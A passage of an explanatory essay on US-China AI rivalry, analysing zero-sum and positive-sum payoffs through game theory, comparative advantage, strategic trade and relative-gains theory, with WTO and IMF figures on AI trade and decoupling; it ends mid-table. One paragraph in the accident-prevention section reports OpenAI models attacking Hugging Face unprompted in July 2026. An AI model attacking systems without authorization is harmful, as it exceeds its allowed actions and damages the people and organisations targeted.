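# Zero-Sum and Positive-Sum Competition in AI: What Global Trade Interdependence Means for Governance

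## What makes a rivalry zero-sum or positive-sum

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). They compete to build the most capable systems and to sell them abroad, and each worries about what the other might do with a lead. Their firms also buy many of the chips, machines, minerals and ideas they need for AI from each other and from the same third countries. Whether this trade softens the rivalry depends partly on whether the rivalry is zero-sum or positive-sum. In a zero-sum contest, each side's gain is the other's loss. In a positive-sum contest, at least one available outcome leaves both sides better off than they would be without an agreement or exchange.

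American policy leans heavily towards the zero-sum view. The White House wrote in its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". When a reporter asked President Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

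Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson, argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that AI has no finish line comparable to planting the first flag on the Moon, and that a leader's discoveries soon reach its competitors. Babic and Wong go further in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), likening the contest to a stag hunt, a game that rewards cooperation. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, expressed a similar view in autumn 2026, when he said that relations should be "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle" (ChinaTechNews.com, *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026).

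Both governments have practical reasons for their choice of words. Talk of a race supports the Trump administration's case against regulating AI companies, as Arbel and Tokson point out, while Beijing's case against American export controls, which ban or require licenses for sales of advanced chips to China, benefits from talk of cooperation. None of the people cited here denies that the two countries compete. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that in May 2026 Xie himself called competition in AI "only natural". The disagreement is about the payoffs, meaning what each country gets if both race, if neither does, or if only one does.

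### Three kinds of game

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, such payoffs can be written in a table. Suppose chipmakers in two countries, A and B, sell to the same customers. Each government can leave its chipmakers alone or subsidize their sales. Each cell below shows two invented payoffs, A's first and B's second, in percentage points of market share gained or lost.

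| | B leaves them alone | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves them alone | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| A pushes | +10, −10 | 0, 0 |

This game is zero-sum. Each pair of numbers adds up to zero because market shares always add up to 100 percent. Each government does better by pushing, whatever the other does, so both push and their shares stay the same. Neither can then improve its result by changing only its own choice. If A stopped while B continued, A would lose ten points. Game theorists call this kind of outcome a Nash equilibrium, which is stable but not necessarily good for anyone.

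Subsidies cost money, of course. Suppose that pushing costs a government the equivalent of three points of share.

| | B leaves them alone | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves them alone | 0, 0 | −10, +7 |
| A pushes | +7, −10 | −3, −3 |

The contest is now negative-sum because pushing lowers the total, and when both governments push, both end up worse off than they began. But each government still does better by pushing, whatever the other does (7 rather than 0, or −3 rather than −10), so the bottom right cell is again the only equilibrium.

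This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two robbers in separate cells. Whatever the other does, each gets a lighter punishment by confessing, but both do worse when both confess than when both keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as an order of four payoffs:

$$T > R > P > S$$

Here $T$ is the temptation to defect alone, $R$ the reward when both cooperate, $P$ the punishment when both defect, and $S$ the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. In the subsidy table, these payoffs are 7, 0, −3 and −10. Only their order matters for the dilemma, so a government can face a dilemma without knowing the exact stakes.

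Trade can have the same structure, even though it makes both sides better off. In another story from the encyclopedia, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. Each can give their cap away or keep it. If each values the other's cap at twice their own, and the payoff from no exchange is set at 0, the payoffs are as follows (Bill's first).

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
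|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| Bill keeps | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The swap makes this game positive-sum. But each would do even better by taking the other's cap and keeping their own, so without a way to enforce the bargain, they don't trade. Contracts and courts are one way to enforce it. Courts are weak between states, so states often have to rely on the prospect of further business instead.

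Whether the threat of losing future trade keeps two traders honest depends on how long they expect to keep trading. Suppose Bill and Rose meet every week with new caps, and each stops giving for good once the other cheats. Honest dealing brings 1 a week, while cheating brings 2 once and nothing afterwards. If $\delta$ is the chance that another week follows, honesty is worth $1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\delta)$, which is more than 2 whenever $\delta$ is above one half. Nash made the general point in the early 1950s, in comments on an experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. They had asked two colleagues to play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the players did not simply defect throughout. A trader who expects this week's deal to be the last, or who will soon be able to do without the other, has much less reason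 to be honest.

A negative-sum contest can leave room for a positive-sum deal, because the two are measured from different baselines. The subsidy contest is negative-sum relative to the start, since without an agreement both governments fall from 0 to −3. A deal to stop subsidising is positive-sum relative to that outcome, since it brings both back to 0. People who call an arms race a disaster for both sides may therefore have the same payoffs in mind as people who see large gains in arms control.

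### The stag hunt

Babic and Wong use a different game for their comparison, the stag hunt. It goes back to a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2001) observes in *The Stag Hunt* that Rousseau did not say what a hare or a share of the deer is worth, or how likely the hunt is to succeed. The Stanford encyclopedia fills the gap with these numbers.

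| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The reward for mutual cooperation is now higher than the temptation to defect alone, so each player does best by matching the other's choice. This gives two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both players prefer the first, but they may still miss it for lack of trust. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability $p$, hunting stag is worth $4p$ on average and hunting hare is worth a certain 3, so A should hunt stag only if $p$ is above three quarters. Raising the payoff for a lone stag hunter from 0 to 2 would lower that threshold to one half.

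For AI, Babic and Wong say, the stag is partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other, and partly the gains from commercial development. This is plausible but loosely argued. They reason from the fact that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, but a stag hunt is defined by the order of the payoffs, which is open to dispute. If both governments would rather test new systems carefully together than skip the tests while the rival is careful, accident prevention is a stag hunt, and reassurance can be enough to secure cooperation. If a government would prefer to skip the tests and pull ahead, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance only makes it safer to defect.

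The distinction also matters for one of Arbel and Tokson's main charges, that calling AI a race helps to create one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds in kind, and the other takes that response as proof that it was threatened all along. This argument makes sense in a stag hunt, because a government that expects its rival to race should race as well. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side's best choice is the same whatever it expects the other to do, so milder language alone would change little.

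### One rivalry, several games

A contest over market share is zero-sum because shares always add up to 100 percent, but a contest over revenue can be positive-sum even when it is fierce. Suppose the first table showed revenue instead of market share, and that when both governments push, prices fall and so many new buyers arrive that each country gains 5. Each country still wants the other's customers, and would gain 10 if it alone pushed, but both end up richer than before even when they compete hardest.

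AI companies similarly benefit from their rivals' work. Arbel and Tokson recall that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The Chinese company DeepSeek built some of its models on Llama, a model that Meta had released openly, and Meta reportedly then set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well. Other transfers are harder to call an exchange because one company gains without the other's agreement. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on the answers of Anthropic's models.

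The two countries' interests overlap most clearly in preventing accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an American company, without anyone having ordered it, and the defenders used a Chinese model to stop them. As an ambassador, Xie had reason to emphasize this episode, but an American company did benefit from a rival country's product. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation on safety should go on alongside competition. By Xie's account, the two governments held a first AI dialogue during President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments can therefore be in a zero-sum game over shares of the chip market and, at the same time, in something closer to a stag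 hunt over accidents.

Governments can also change whether a rivalry is zero-sum by changing its rules. In August 2026, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about a report that Washington planned to bar members of its AI Opportunity Partnership from joining duplicate initiatives. The ministry's spokesman urged all parties to drop the "zero-sum mentality", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). China is promoting its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. While countries are free to join both groups, either group can gain a member without taking one from the other, but an exclusive rule would make any country that joins one group unavailable to the other.

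"The AI race" is probably too broad a category, because it covers several races that do not all have the same payoffs. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five between the United States and China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the world's AI suppliers and standards. A better military system on one side can make the other less safe, but a Chinese hospital that uses AI well does not make an American one worse off.

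### How production spread across borders

This competition involves a lot of trade because neither country makes its own AI from start to finish, for reasons older than the AI industry. From the 1980s, cheaper shipping and communications let manufacturers split production into stages and put each stage where it cost least. Governments also cut tariffs, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Chipmaking split up too, as many American firms came to design chips without owning factories, while the Taiwanese company TSMC, founded in 1987, manufactured chips to other firms' designs. ASML, a Dutch company, came to build the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Specialising made each stage better and cheaper, but it also made the best suppliers very hard to replace.

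AI draws on six main inputs: chips, the machines that make them, minerals, electricity, existing models that developers build on, and skilled people. All but electricity regularly cross borders, and power stations and grids also need imported equipment. People may be the input that Americans and Chinese share most directly. The Diplomat's *The AI Superpower Rivalry* cites a study of more than 350,000 AI scientists by Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues, who found that most of those moving to China or the United States came from the other country. A Georgetown University database listed 47,715 articles with both American and Chinese authors, compared with 18,400 for the United States and Britain, the next largest pairing.

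### Three open questions

Whether all this exchange makes the rivalry less zero-sum depends on three things, and each affects a different part of the tables.

Whether a rivalry is zero-sum depends on what the states value. If each side gains 5, a government that cares about its own income will be pleased, but one that cares only about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival, will see no gain. Between two governments that care only about relative gains, every game is zero-sum, however much wealth the trade creates.

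In the cap story, Bill and Rose are exactly as well off as before if they don't trade. But a country whose factories stop when a foreign supplier cuts it off is left worse off. If the supplier can bear the break more easily, it can demand concessions by threatening to stop trading.

If leading in AI brings lasting dominance, the temptation to defect is very strong, because the winner may not need to care about later cooperation. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would last. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. They accept that other leads have lasted for decades, notably in the most advanced lithography, which depends on huge investment and on manufacturing knowledge that nobody has fully written down. A country could therefore lose its lead in models within months but keep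 its lead in chipmaking machines for much longer. The hardest case for their argument is AI that improves itself, since a short lead might then grow faster than rivals could copy it. They expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up, but a government that rejects this forecast has a much stronger reason to race.

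## How trade makes both sides richer, and when a rival's progress does harm

Bill and Rose gain from swapping caps because their tastes differ. Countries can gain from trade even when their people all want the same things, and even when one country is better at making everything. They only need to differ in what they make relatively cheaply. The English economist David Ricardo published this idea, called comparative advantage, in 1817. According to Ruffin, of the University of Houston, the American economist Paul Samuelson chose it when asked to name a law of economics that was both true and non-trivial. But as Samuelson showed in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004), the same law implies that a trading partner's progress can make a country permanently poorer. His example, with the goods renamed, illustrates both points.

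### A worked example

Suppose the United States has 100 hours of labour and China has 1,000, and both can make servers and packages of AI software. The numbers are invented and deliberately extreme.

| Hours needed to make one | Software package | Server |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 2 |
| China | 20 | 5 |

American workers make software 40 times as fast as Chinese workers, but servers only 2.5 times as fast. The gains from trade depend on how much of one good each country gives up to make the other. American workers take two hours to make a server and give up four packages of software to do it. Chinese workers take five hours but give up only a quarter of a package. China therefore has a comparative advantage in servers, and the United States has one in software.

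Samuelson assumes that people in both countries spend half their income on each good, so without trade each country uses half its labour to make each one.

| | Software packages | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, no trade | 100 | 25 |
| China, no trade | 25 | 100 |
| World, no trade | 125 | 125 |
| World, each country specialising | 200 | 200 |

Nobody works longer, yet the world has 60 percent more of both goods. Americans gain if they can buy a server for less than four packages, and the Chinese gain if they can sell one for more than a quarter of a package, so both gain at any price in between. The price determines who gets most of the benefit. Nearly all of it goes to China at 3.9 packages per server, and to the United States at 0.3. Two countries can therefore bargain hard over a trade they both want.

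Here supply and demand set the price of a server at one package, since there are 200 of each and people spend equally on both. Each country ends up with 100 packages and 100 servers. Samuelson measures a country's real income by multiplying the two quantities and taking the square root, which gives 50 for each country without trade and 100 with it.

The example also shows why low Chinese wages don't drive American workers out of every industry. At this price, an hour's work earns two packages in the United States and a fifth of a package in China, so American labour costs ten times as much. This makes American workers more expensive for making servers, where they are only 2.5 times as productive, but cheaper for writing software, where they are 40 times as productive.

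### Scale, variety and knowledge

Ricardo's argument depends on countries being different, but a lot of trade is between rich countries that make similar things. Much of this trade comes from economies of scale, which make each unit cheaper as output grows. Suppose a chip costs $1 billion to design and each copy costs $1,000 to make, and two countries each need a million chips. If each country designs its own, a chip costs $2,000 on average. If they share one design, the average falls to $1,500.

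They could also keep both designs and sell each in both countries. The average cost would still be $2,000, but every buyer could choose between two chips, perhaps one suited to training AI models and one to running them. Paul Krugman, another American economist, built this gain from variety into trade theory in 1979. For AI, the range of parts may matter as much as their price, because a data centre needs many specialised components and no single country makes all of them well.

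Knowledge spreads along with goods. A buyer can take a machine apart, an engineer can learn from a supplier, and any laboratory can use a published method without its inventor losing it. This raises productivity in the country that learns, and the inventor's country gains too if the learner's exports get cheaper or its own discoveries flow back. But the learner can also become a competitor, which is the case Samuelson's second result covers.

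### When a trading partner catches up

Samuelson first supposes that China gets better at making what it already exports. If a Chinese server takes 1.25 hours instead of 5, China makes 800 servers, the price falls to a quarter of a package, and the United States gets 400 servers for the 100 packages that used to buy 100. Real income doubles in both countries. Something similar happened in 2025, though with less benefit to the seller. China's goods exports grew 9.2 percent in volume but only 5.5 percent in value, according to the World Trade Organization's (WTO) *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026), so foreign buyers got more for each dollar. The WTO attributed this partly to excess capacity and weak demand inside China rather than to new inventions.

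Now suppose China gets better at making software, which the United States exports. Samuelson worked out the case in which a software package takes 1.25 hours to make in China, and the other rows below follow from the same assumptions.

| Chinese hours per package | Price of a server (packages) | US real income | China's real income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 71 | 141 |
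| 1.25 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.625 | 8 | 71 | 283 |

As long as China needs at least five hours to make a software package, it still does better by making servers and buying American software, so trade doesn't change. Below five hours, some Chinese workers switch to software, fewer servers reach the market, and each server trades for more packages. This worsens America's terms of trade, meaning the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. At 2.5 hours, the United States gets only 50 servers for the 100 packages it sells.

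At 1.25 hours, both countries give up four packages for each server, so they have no reason to trade. The United States is back to the 100 packages and 25 servers it had before trade began. Its income is half what it was under the earlier trade, but it can't fall any lower, because Americans can always make both goods themselves. If Chinese software gets cheaper still, the United States switches to exporting servers and buying software, and its income recovers.

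At 2.5 hours, a trade barrier would make the damage worse, since closing the border would cut American income from 71 to 50. Keeping China from learning to write software would, in this model, keep American income at 100. Samuelson's argument is therefore a better case for guarding know-how than for tariffs, provided that the protection works, costs little, and doesn't lose the country ideas that would have come back to it.

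That trade ends completely is a quirk of a model with only two goods. In an appendix, Samuelson adds a third good that both countries make at first. When China doubles its productivity in that good, American producers stop making it and trade grows, but American real income falls by about 21 percent, from 52.9 to 42.0. World income rises by 19 percent. The United States is still better off trading, since its real income without trade would be 33.3.

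Samuelson was answering prominent economists, including Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve; Gregory Mankiw, then the White House's chief economic adviser; and Jagdish Bhagwati of Columbia University (Lohr, 2004, *An Elder Challenges Outsourcing's Orthodoxy*). By Samuelson's account, the mainstream argument was that a country's winners from freer trade must in the long run gain more than its losers lose. He called this "dead wrong" as a general rule about changes over time. He did not conclude that the United States should protect its industries, and warned that a democracy trying to defend itself may end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". Inventions abroad will sometimes help a country and sometimes hurt it, but accepting both may be better than imposing tariffs written by lobbyists. He also thought that workers who lose get no comfort from knowing the winners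 could compensate them if that never happens.

The size of such a loss depends on how much a country sells. If American net exports of AI models were worth 1 percent of national income and Chinese competition cut their price by 30 percent, the direct loss would be about 0.3 percent of income. The country would lose little, though the loss would be painful for the companies. The country also gains whenever the price of one of its net imports falls, and for the United States these include many kinds of hardware.

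### Industries that stay where they start

In Samuelson's example, costs determine where each industry goes. Where economies of scale are strong, history can determine this instead. A newcomer starts small and so has high costs, which means an established producer can keep an industry even if another country would have done it equally well. Ralph Gomory, a mathematician and former head of research at IBM, and the economist William Baumol studied such industries in *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000). They found that the world's industries can be divided among countries in many stable ways, some of which favour one country over another.

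A small model shows why. It has two countries with equal workforces and ten industries, each of which ends up in one country. People everywhere spend a tenth of their income on each industry's product, and doubling the workers in an industry multiplies its output by 2.8. The table sets each country's real income at 100 when each has five industries.

| Industries held by the leader | Leader's real income | Partner's real income |
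|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 116 | 78 |
| 7 | 124 | 53 |
| 8 | 120 | 30 |
| 9 | 104 | 12 |

Each extra industry gives the leader a larger share of the world's spending, but it also spreads the leader's workers more thinly, so its industries lose scale and the world makes less in total. Up to seven industries, the leader gains more from the larger share than it loses from the smaller total. Beyond seven, the leader would be better off if its partner took over one of its industries.

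Gomory and Baumol reach the same conclusion through a more general argument. A rich country gains from the early development of a very poor trading partner, but past some point it loses from the partner's further development. The two countries' interests conflict in the range between the outcome that is best for one and the outcome that is best for the other, though neither country does best by dominating every industry.

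The argument assumes that an established industry is hard to dislodge, which is true only while the technology stays much the same. Intel led the world in chip manufacturing for decades, then fell behind on new production methods and lost the lead to TSMC. Governments also can't use Gomory and Baumol's model to predict which industries will hold their value, and guessing wrong is expensive.

### Subsidies that move profits between countries

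In a 1985 paper, the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer described a different way for one country to gain at another's expense. They considered two companies from different countries that sell the same product in a third country. With only two sellers, the price can stay well above cost, and a government can help its own company win a bigger share of the profit.

Suppose an American and a Chinese company each make a chip for $10, and the price in dollars is 100 minus their combined sales in millions. Without subsidies, each sells 30 million chips at $40 and makes a profit of $900 million. Now suppose the American government pays its company $18 for each chip sold. The American company expands to 42 million, the price drops to $34, and the Chinese company cuts back to 24 million because selling more would reduce its profit. The table gives each country's profit in millions of dollars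 after deducting the subsidy, with the American figure first.

| | China does not subsidise | China subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| US does not subsidise | 900, 900 | 576, 1,008 |
| US subsidises | 1,008, 576 | 648, 648 |

A lone subsidy earns the United States $108 million more than it costs, but when both governments subsidise, the two exporting countries lose $504 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier contest over market share. The two subsidies also lower the price to $28, which gains buyers $792 million, so a subsidy war can be positive-sum for the world even when it is negative-sum for the rivals.

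The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman found in 1986 that if companies compete by setting prices, rather than by choosing how much to sell, the best policy is usually to tax exports instead of subsidising them. A government would therefore have to know how the companies compete, and most of the people who could tell it work for the companies seeking the subsidy. High profits also attract new companies, and once enough have entered, the subsidy mostly benefits foreign customers.

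### Krugman's objection

Krugman helped develop these theories of scale and strategic trade, then became the best-known critic of the politics built on them. In a 1994 essay, *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*, he argued that countries do not compete the way companies do. Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers and buys almost nothing from Pepsi, so it has little reason to mind if Pepsi fails. The United States and its trading partners, by contrast, are each other's customers and suppliers. And while a company that can't compete closes, a country that becomes less productive still exports what it is relatively best at, at lower wages.

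He also checked whether foreign competition had held down American incomes. Between 1973 and 1990, when Japan and Germany were catching up, American output per hour grew by 0.73 percent a year, while the purchasing power of that output, adjusted for import prices, grew by 0.65 percent. The gap of 0.08 percentage points is roughly the drag from worse terms of trade. The much larger slowdown since the 1960s came from weak productivity growth at home. Samuelson published his version of the mechanism ten years after this analysis, but the period was close to a real-world test of it, and the harm was small.

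Krugman's figures cover a whole economy over two decades, so a country that earns much of its income from a few AI products could still suffer serious losses. Taiwan would have more to lose than the United States if a rival learned to make the best chips. His argument is also about living standards, so it is less relevant to a government that values its position relative to other countries above its income.

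### Chips, cloud services and AI models

Advanced chipmaking fits both Gomory and Baumol's argument and Brander and Spencer's. Factories cost tens of billions of dollars, manufacturers learn by producing, and very few companies remain at the frontier, so an early lead tends to last and profits can be high. A successful subsidy can move a factory and some of those profits, but fewer than it seems, because much of the money goes abroad to pay for Dutch, Japanese or American machines. And since chips go into nearly everything else, a country harms its own AI companies if making chips at home makes them more expensive.

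Cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet, are a more mixed case. The industry favours large companies, and customers who build their systems around one supplier find it hard to leave, so governments have profits to compete for. But suppliers often build data centres near their customers, and much of the spending on construction, electricity and staff stays in the customer's country. The supplier's home country therefore gains less from winning a foreign cloud market than one would expect from the sales figures.

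AI models probably come closest to Samuelson's case. Training a model is expensive and copying it is cheap, so economies of scale are extreme, but a lead is hard to keep, as OpenAI found with its first reasoning model. When a Chinese model becomes a good substitute for an American one, American companies have to cut their prices. The United States as a whole loses some export income, but the price cuts at home mostly move money from American AI companies to American businesses that use AI. A country that imports its models, as most do, simply gains. If some suppliers give their models away, a subsidy also has little profit to capture.

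These exceptions do not make trade as a whole zero-sum. Certain changes in a partner's technology or in the location of an industry can leave one country worse off than it was, but both countries still gain from trading.

### How fast trade in AI goods is growing

World trade in goods that AI depends on, such as chips and servers, grew in value by 16 percent in 2024, 31 percent in 2025 and 67 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the WTO's latest figures (Keaten, 2026, *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*). These goods accounted for 47 percent of all growth in goods trade in that half-year. The WTO had earlier estimated lower growth for 2025, at 21.9 percent, to $4.18 trillion, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. This trade made up about one-sixth of all goods trade, according to eTrade for all's account of the March data.

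Not all of this growth is extra hardware. In the first half of 2026, world goods trade rose 15 percent in dollars but only 3.5 percent in volume. Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026) attributes the gap to higher energy prices and strong demand for AI goods. Where prices have risen, part of the growth is income moving from buyers to the few places that make the goods.

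American trade policy has been easier on AI-related goods than on most others. The United States imported 38.3 percent more AI-related goods in 2025 and 1.2 percent less of everything else, the WTO found, and it exempted many of the fast-growing categories from its new tariffs. Its imports from China fell by 29 percent that year, which cut China's share of American imports from 13.8 to 9.3 percent. But it bought much more from Taiwan, Vietnam and Thailand, and China's exports to Southeast Asia rose by 13.4 percent. The WTO notes that some of China's exports to Asia are parts for products that other countries will eventually buy. The United States and China therefore probably still get some of the gains from trading with each other through third countries, though at a higher cost.

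AI may also increase trade in other things. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) projected that AI could raise the value of world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, compared with a world without advances in AI. World output would be 12 to 13 percent higher, according to eTrade for all. The projection combines cheaper trade, new AI services that companies can sell across borders, and faster productivity growth in the industries that trade most. The scenarios differ in policy and in how far poorer countries catch up in technology, and the WTO says the benefits will be shared widely only if trade is open. These figures estimate what AI would add, partly through trade, so they don't measure what the United States and China gain from trading with each other.

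### What decoupling would cost

The broadest estimates concern a general breakdown of trade. In its 2026 report on world trade, the WTO compared several possible trade systems with its baseline for 2050. *Erosion of multilateral trade rules could cut global exports by over 25%* (Messenger, 2026) gives the results.

| Trading system | World exports | World output |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger common rules | +17.9% | +2.9% |
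| Rival geopolitical blocs | −18.6% | −5.1% |
| Separate trade deals instead of common rules | −26.9% | −6.9% |

Stronger rules would help the poorest countries most, raising their output by up to 7.7 percent. Feng (2026) reported in *WTO报告推演三种未来情景* that the WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger, stressed that these are simulations, not forecasts. The simulations cover all kinds of trade, so only part of the loss would come from technology.

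In 2023, staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave a wider range for the cost of fragmentation: 0.2 to 7 percent of world output, and 8 to 12 percent in some countries if technology also split, according to the Inquirer's *IMF says fragmentation could cost global economy up to 7% of GDP* (2023). Low-income countries and poorer consumers in rich ones, who have benefited from cheap imports, would bear the heaviest burden, according to Daily Sabah's *Fragmentation could cost global economy up to 7% of GDP*.

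The most useful study of technology specifically is still an older IMF paper, *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021). It models barriers high enough to remove at least 95 percent of the trade in electronics, machinery and transport equipment between rival groups. It considers a split between China and the United States, and one between China and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In some versions other countries can still trade with both sides, and in others each has to join the side it trades with most. The table shows the long-run change in output from one source of loss, workers and capital shifting into things a country makes less well.

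| Split | China | US | South Korea | Germany | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and US, others free | −0.6% | −0.4% | +0.1% | 0.0% | +0.4% |
| China and US, others choose | −1.4% | −0.7% | −2.0% | −3.3% | +0.8% |
| China and OECD, others free | −2.8% | −0.3% | −2.9% | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| China and OECD, others choose | −3.9% | −0.3% | −3.0% | −0.5% | +0.3% |

The fall in trade and investment causes a second loss, and a third comes from the slower spread of knowledge, which the IMF economists estimated from patents and research spending. Together the three losses amount to about 5 percent of output in many economies. That was about ten times the estimated cost of trade tariffs, according to Bloomberg's *IMF's Berger Warns China Tech Decoupling Would Hurt Global Economy* (2021).

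Some of the largest losses fall on countries that didn't start the dispute. South Korea loses heavily if it has to choose a side, because its factories buy from and sell to both, while Mexico gains by taking over Chinese sales to the United States. The model leaves out foreign investment, government efforts to replace lost suppliers, and the incompatible technical standards that could make a split hard to reverse. It also predates the AI boom. Trade in AI hardware has since grown so much that a sudden break today would probably cost more than the model implies, although China has had five more years to build up its own suppliers.

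The United States loses output in every version, which supports the view that cutting technological ties is negative-sum. But it loses much less than China, partly because trade is a smaller part of its economy. In the harshest split, China loses 3.9 percent of its output and the United States loses 0.3 percent. A government that cared mainly about the gap between the two economies might count that as a success.

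## When states care about being ahead

A government that accepts a small loss to inflict a larger one on its rival may be protecting itself rather than acting out of spite. Governments can spend income on weapons as well as hospitals, and no court or police force protects weaker states from stronger ones. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a higher authority anarchy. If trade makes both the United States and China richer but China gains more, China can add more to its armed forces, and the United States can't be sure how China will use them.

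The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" rather than whether both will gain. If one state gets twice as much from a deal as the other, it may use the difference to damage or even destroy its partner. States can have this worry even if neither is hostile when they make the deal, because each may be unsure what the other will want later.

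### Grieco's argument and the liberal reply

Joseph Grieco developed this idea in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was defending realism, the school that explains world politics mainly through power and insecurity, against liberals such as Robert Keohane and Charles Lipson. The liberals saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation and thought repeated dealings and international institutions could reduce it. Grieco replied that a state that expects its partner to gain more may turn down a deal, even if everyone would honour it and the state itself would gain a lot.

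Grieco called states "defensive positionalists" because they all fear that others will move ahead of them, though they don't necessarily want the largest possible lead themselves. Keohane thought such fears would block cooperation only over inherently scarce things like status, and Lipson expected them only in security matters. Grieco thought states also had these fears about trade and money, and that the fears were weaker between allies but never absent.

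Some of his best evidence comes from European countries that were at peace with each other. A plan for monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany gained too much. This fits his theory, but a government that leaves because its own burden is too heavy may not care what West Germany gains. Norway is a clearer case. It opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation for years, then came to support it in the late 1960s as it grew more confident of getting a satisfactory share of the gains alongside Sweden.

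### Putting a number on the concern

A simple formula shows how much such concerns matter:

$$U = V - rR$$

Here $U$ is the value a state puts on a deal, $V$ is its own gain, $R$ is its rival's gain, and $r$ is the weight it gives to relative position. A state with $r = 0$ ignores its rival's gain, while a state with $r = 1$ counts each dollar its rival gains as a dollar it loses itself.

Suppose a deal is worth 3 to country A and 5 to country B. A values it at $3 - 5r$, so A accepts only if $r$ is below 0.6. B values it at $5 - 3r$ and always accepts.

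| Weight on relative position (r) | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

When both countries have the same $r$, the two values always add up to a fixed share of the total gain:

$$(V - rR) + (R - rV) = (1 - r)(V + R)$$

The game is therefore strictly zero-sum only when $r$ is 1. When $r$ is 0.8, A refuses the deal, but another split of the same gains would be acceptable to both countries. If B pays 1 to A, each country gains 4 and values the deal at $4(1 - r)$, which is positive whenever $r$ is below 1. Governments do make such payments. Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry, and Italy and Ireland received special subsidies for joining the European Monetary System.

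One country may also care more about relative position than the other. If America's $r$ were 1 and China's were 0.5, the United States would insist on gaining more than China, while China would accept anything above half of America's gain. They could still agree on any split between even and two to one in America's favour.

Grieco's formula was slightly different: $U = V - k(R - V)$, where $k$ measures how much a state cares about the gap. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) applies it to a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. With a $k$ of 0.7, the first state values the deal at $25 - 0.7 \times 35 = 0.5$ and accepts, although Grieco had written that a state would refuse whenever its partner gained more. Grieco's formula gives the same decisions as the simpler one if $r = k/(1+k)$, which is below 1 however large $k$ is, so a state that follows it is never in a completely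 zero-sum game.

Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A state may resent an ally for gaining more from an alliance but still join it if the alternative is conquest by a common enemy.

A more basic criticism is that the debate confuses making a deal with dividing its gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, draws on R. Harrison Wagner to argue that states bargain over things they can divide, so more for one means less for the other. This is true of the division, but both sides can still gain from making the deal, as with the servers and software earlier.

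### How a stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma

Caring about relative position can also change which game two governments are playing. In the stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate get 4 each, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If each hunter has an $r$ of 0.5, the payoffs change as follows.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
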